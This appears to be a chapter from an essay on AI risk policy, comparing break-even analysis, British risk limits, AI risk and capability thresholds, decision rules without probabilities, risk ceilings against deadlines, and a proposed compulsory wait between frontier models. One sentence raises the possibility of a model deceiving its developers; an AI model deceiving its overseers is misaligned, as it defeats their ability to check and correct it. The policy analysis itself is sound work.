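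The main defence of putting a price on lives is that governments imply one through their decisions even when they refuse to state it. Suppose a government turns down a $1 billion programme that would cut the chance of everyone's death by one in a million. The programme would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so the government has acted as though each were worth less than $125,000. If it also spends $10 million per life saved on safer roads, stating a price would expose the inconsistency and show that it could save more lives in expectation by moving the money.

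This argument is strong as a guide to spending money on existing dangers, but weaker as a reason to let someone create a new one. A judge who turns down a $1 million bribe hasn't valued a fair verdict at more than $1 million, because the judge had no right to sell the verdict. Someone who objects to a developer risking eight billion lives can likewise refuse to name a price, on the grounds that the developer has no right to take the risk.

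## What can guide the decision when no optimum can be calculated?

Someone who refuses to put a price on eight billion lives still has to decide what AI developers may do. So does a government that accepts a price but can't tell how much its spending would lower the risk. Both can use methods that need less information than the marginal rule.

### How much would the money have to achieve?

Break-even analysis starts from the cost of a programme and works out how much harm it would have to prevent to be worth the money. Suppose the United States, with 335 million people, spends $10 billion a year on AI safety. At a VSL of $10 million, the programme pays for itself if it lowers each person's yearly risk of death by

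$10 billion / (335 million × $10 million) ≈ 3 in a million,

which would save about 1,000 lives a year on average. Nobody has to estimate exactly what the programme will achieve, only whether it is likely to do better than that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows roughly how demanding the figure is. Its slow-progress forecast was a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, each person's risk would be about 42 in a million per year, and the programme would have to remove about 7% of that risk. At the rapid-progress forecast of 5%, removing about 1.4% would be enough.

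The programme could also pay for itself without preventing a catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging accidents may become a normal part of using AI, because people are adding unpredictable agents to already complicated systems. He cites scenarios in which a single incident costs from millions to billions of dollars. Preventing ten $1 billion incidents a year would cover the programme's $10 billion cost, even if it saved no lives.

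Those scenarios come from an October 2025 report by RAND, a US research institute, on what must be true for the benefits of different measures against AI risks to justify their costs. A study described on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026) uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

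Breaking even is a low standard, however. Without precautions, the chemical plant's expected harm is $20 million a year. Its owner could spend almost that much on safety and still break even, but the best budget is only $4.6 million. A break-even test can rule out a programme that has no realistic chance of being worth its cost, but it can't show whether a smaller programme would be better. Someone must also judge whether a 7% reduction is plausible, and people who disagree about whether safety research works will disagree about that too.

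### A limit on what each person has to bear

A regulator can instead set a limit on risk that no benefit to other people can override. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, normally treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

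British courts have interpreted "reasonably practicable" in a way that favours safety. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, a company can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The courts haven't fixed a number for this. If a regulator drew the line at three times the benefit, the plant's owner would keep spending until

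−p′(x)L = 1/3,

which gives $6.8 million a year instead of $4.6 million.

The British limit for the public is stricter still, at a 0.01% chance of death per year. At the social optimum, each of the plant's 70 neighbours faces a 0.2% chance, 20 times the limit. To meet the limit, the owner would have to spend $10.6 million a year. At that level, another dollar spent on safety would prevent only five cents of expected harm, so the owner could reasonably stop there.

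Going from the optimum to the limit costs about $41 million for each life saved, even after subtracting the damage it prevents to the plant. A government could save more lives by spending that money elsewhere. The argument for the limit is that the neighbours shouldn't have to face a 1 in 500 risk every year just because precautions are cheaper somewhere else. The limit takes into account who bears the risk, which a benefit-cost test does not. It also puts the burden of proving that the plant is safe enough on the company.

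That burden of proof would be very hard for an AI developer to meet. Accident records can't show that a new technology's yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, and no other method of estimating that risk is reliable. A limit on each person's risk also ignores how many people could die together. An AI with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would meet the limit for the public, yet it would cause an expected 800,000 deaths a year. British regulators therefore also consider how many people a single accident could kill.

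### Which thresholds do AI developers use?

No such limits exist for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that global governance efforts have not yet agreed on how much AI risk is tolerable, and argues that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable requires democratic deliberation.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two ways of setting a limit in a 2024 paper, "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI". A risk threshold states a probability of harm that is too high. A capability threshold states what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Risk thresholds are better grounded because people care about risk itself, but capabilities are much easier to test. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability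 thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, largely leaves companies to decide how much risk to accept. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must state in advance how it will judge whether a severe risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do, and it must allow a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so two companies can follow it and accept very different risks.

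Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends starting with rough if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if its model gains a certain ability. He argues that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, so companies should adopt imperfect commitments now, notice what goes wrong and revise them, much as they do with their products. On this view, critics should pay less attention to a commitment's lack of rigour and more to how often the company improves it.

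This seems right about the early stages, since a company with a rough threshold at least has to test its models before it releases them. But a company that can revise a threshold can also weaken it once keeping it becomes expensive. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had learned something or just wanted to release the model.

### Choosing without probabilities

Some decision rules need no probabilities at all. Suppose a government must decide whether a company may release a new AI model, and nobody can say how likely it is that models of this kind are dangerous. If they are, some harm will happen even without the release, because other developers have similar models. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

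| | Models are safe | Models are dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −50 | −50 | 30 |
| Hold back | +20 | −20 | −20 | 80 |

Under the maximin rule, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it holds the model back and can lose at most $20 billion.

The minimax regret rule compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. If the government holds the model back and such models are safe, it gets $20 billion when it could have had $100 billion, so its regret is $80 billion. If it releases the model and such models are dangerous, it loses $50 billion when it could have lost $20 billion, so its regret is $30 billion. A government following the rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, so it releases the model.

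The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Releasing the model has the better average result unless the chance of danger is above about 73%, but maximin would rule it out even if the chance were one in a million. Maximin also gives no guidance if extinction is possible whether or not the government releases the model, perhaps because of a rival's AI or a pandemic, since the worst results are then equal.

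Minimax regret accounts for missed benefits, but it also leaves out how likely each case is. Someone following it would release the model even if the chance of danger were 90%, although releasing it would then lose $35 billion on average and holding it back would lose only $16 billion.

Its choice can also depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose the government could also cancel the model and build defences, which would be worth nothing if such models are safe and $40 billion if they are dangerous. The largest regret is then $90 billion for releasing the model, $80 billion for holding it back and $100 billion for building defences. The government now holds the model back instead of releasing it, although the results of those two options haven't changed. Many decision theorists consider this irrational. Supporters of the rule can reply that a new option changes how much the government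 might regret its choice.

Gan uses minimax regret to choose a fixed plan for dividing an AI company's computing power when the regulator doesn't know how safety research works. This suits his problem better than maximin would, because a plan that looks best under the most pessimistic assumptions can waste a lot of effort if research works well. But he still has to list the possibilities and calculate the outcome of each. A regulator who leaves out the possibility that safety research makes AI more capable can choose a plan that does badly if it does.

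Fist, Khan and colleagues use "low-regret" in a looser sense in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would cost little, or be clearly useful, even if the danger never appears. Their recommendations include developing technology to verify international agreements and giving the government more information about automated AI research. They also want measures that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage and that governments are unlikely to misuse.

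Governments can take many of these steps without agreeing on the probability of disaster. Jackson makes a similar case for helping society withstand and recover from AI accidents, which would be useful in several possible futures. But low-regret measures may not be enough if the danger is serious, and a government that took only those would never take an expensive one, such as a long delay, even if it needed one. Fist and colleagues therefore also propose preparing thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

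### Can a developer keep both a risk ceiling and a deadline?

The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways to slow a leading AI company. The company could pause capability research and use all its compute to serve customers. It could give at least 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to published safety research. It could do its research with models that are nine months old. Or it could keep its risk below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

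A regulator can enforce the other three by checking how a company uses its computers and models. The ceiling limits the hazard itself, which is what people care about, but assessors have to estimate it.

A leading developer also can't delay indefinitely if it wants to stay ahead of a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a company can keep risk below a ceiling and still reach every level of capability no more than 12 months late. He uses the takeoff scenario from his other papers, with 18 months of full-speed development and a 75% risk of catastrophe.

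At the end of the takeoff, the state risk without any safety knowledge is h = 2.82 a month. Gan sets the ceiling c for three companies together at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each. Safety knowledge S reduces the hazard by the factor e^(−S), so the companies need

S ≥ ln(h/c) = ln(57) ≈ 4.05.

If all computing power goes to safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month. The companies therefore need at least 17.2 months of research, and the deadline gives them 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, they can't learn enough in time, and no plan can keep both promises. With a ceiling of 1% per company, they would need about 19 months of research, and the minimum productivity would rise to 64% of Gan's assumption.

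Those figures leave no computing power for building the AI, so Gan works out a plan that does build it. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. By the end of that year, it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow the original development path a year late using one eighth of the total instead of half. It uses the rest for safety. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. He leaves open whether any plan works if it is between 57% and 69% as productive.

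If safety research is 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, but customers get nothing for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value of five years' services. If it is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of learning, and they lose 4.1%. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the rule, so the model doesn't account for how a company with no customers would pay for that growth.

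The result depends less on the exact plan than on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model would need only about 10.5 months of research. But if safety research might be almost useless, no regulator can promise both a tight ceiling and a deadline. It has to choose between a ceiling on risk, however long development then takes, and a pause of fixed length, which leaves the risk dependent on how well the research goes.

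### A compulsory wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. This rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the hazard. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait required by the proposed law.

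The rule would slow development only a little as long as models improve gradually. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months, each one makes research 30% faster than the last, and researchers keep using the old model during the wait. A 14-day wait would slow research by about 2%, and a 90-day wait by about 11%. But if each model could build its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year instead of 52. The wait therefore has the most effect when development would otherwise be fastest, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

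It also gives people time to study each model. Anthropic says its separate six-week delay in training helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the number of fixes doesn't measure how much the risk of catastrophe fell. And 90 days may not be long enough to discover that a model is deceiving its developers.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts say the proposal is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

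Other critics think the plan gives the government too much power. In a response that Freedom Bunker quotes, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that large companies with many lawyers could write the rules to keep out competitors. The concern about competitors is easier to address, since the rule could apply only to models at the frontier. The concern about officials has no simple answer, because an agency with the power to extend the wait could use it for bad reasons.

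Regulators would also have to tell whether a company was waiting. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter asks whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of training and moved its computers to the next stage. A compulsory wait would raise similar doubts, and inspectors would need access to the company to check which models its researchers were using.

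### The price inside a threshold

Every limit on risk implies a price for harm, even if the people who set it never mention one. For the chemical plant, a limit of p is also the optimal risk if the loss from an accident is

L = 1/(0.5p)

in millions of dollars. The town's limit of 0.5% therefore implies a loss of $400 million. After subtracting the $300 million of damage to the plant, that leaves about $1.4 million for each of the 70 deaths. Britain's limit of 0.01% implies a loss of $20 billion, or about $281 million per death.

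A right to safety doesn't determine whether the limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, so a regulator who rejects this interpretation and says the limit protects people's rights still has to choose a number. Regulators do this partly by considering what people would have to give up, since they could demand almost no risk if safety required no sacrifice. Britain also lets workers face ten times as much risk as the public, which makes sense if workers receive some benefit in return and have more choice about taking the risk.

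The AI Futures Project's ceiling implies an enormous price for delay. A company that spends a month at the ceiling runs a 1% risk of killing 335 million Americans, which amounts to 3.35 million expected deaths. At a VSL of $10 million, that is a loss of more than $33 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. If three companies stayed at the ceiling for a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30%.

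Hardly anyone thinks a month of faster AI progress is worth $33 trillion, so the ceiling makes more sense as a judgment about rivals. A commenter in the same discussion supposes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it, but only a 60% chance if anyone else does. Anthropic would then lower the risk by staying in the race, even though 20% is far above the acceptable risk in most of the cost-benefit models. If every developer could stop together, the same 20% would be much harder to justify. People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about the ceiling because they disagree about whether rivals would slow down.

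Lotz reports that Amodei says people can never reduce the risks of AI to zero but can make them "very small". How small they should be depends on the cost of further safety, which changes as researchers learn. If each dollar spent on safety at the chemical plant became twice as effective, the best level of risk would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. A regulator who had set the limit at 0.2% and never recorded why could easily leave it there.
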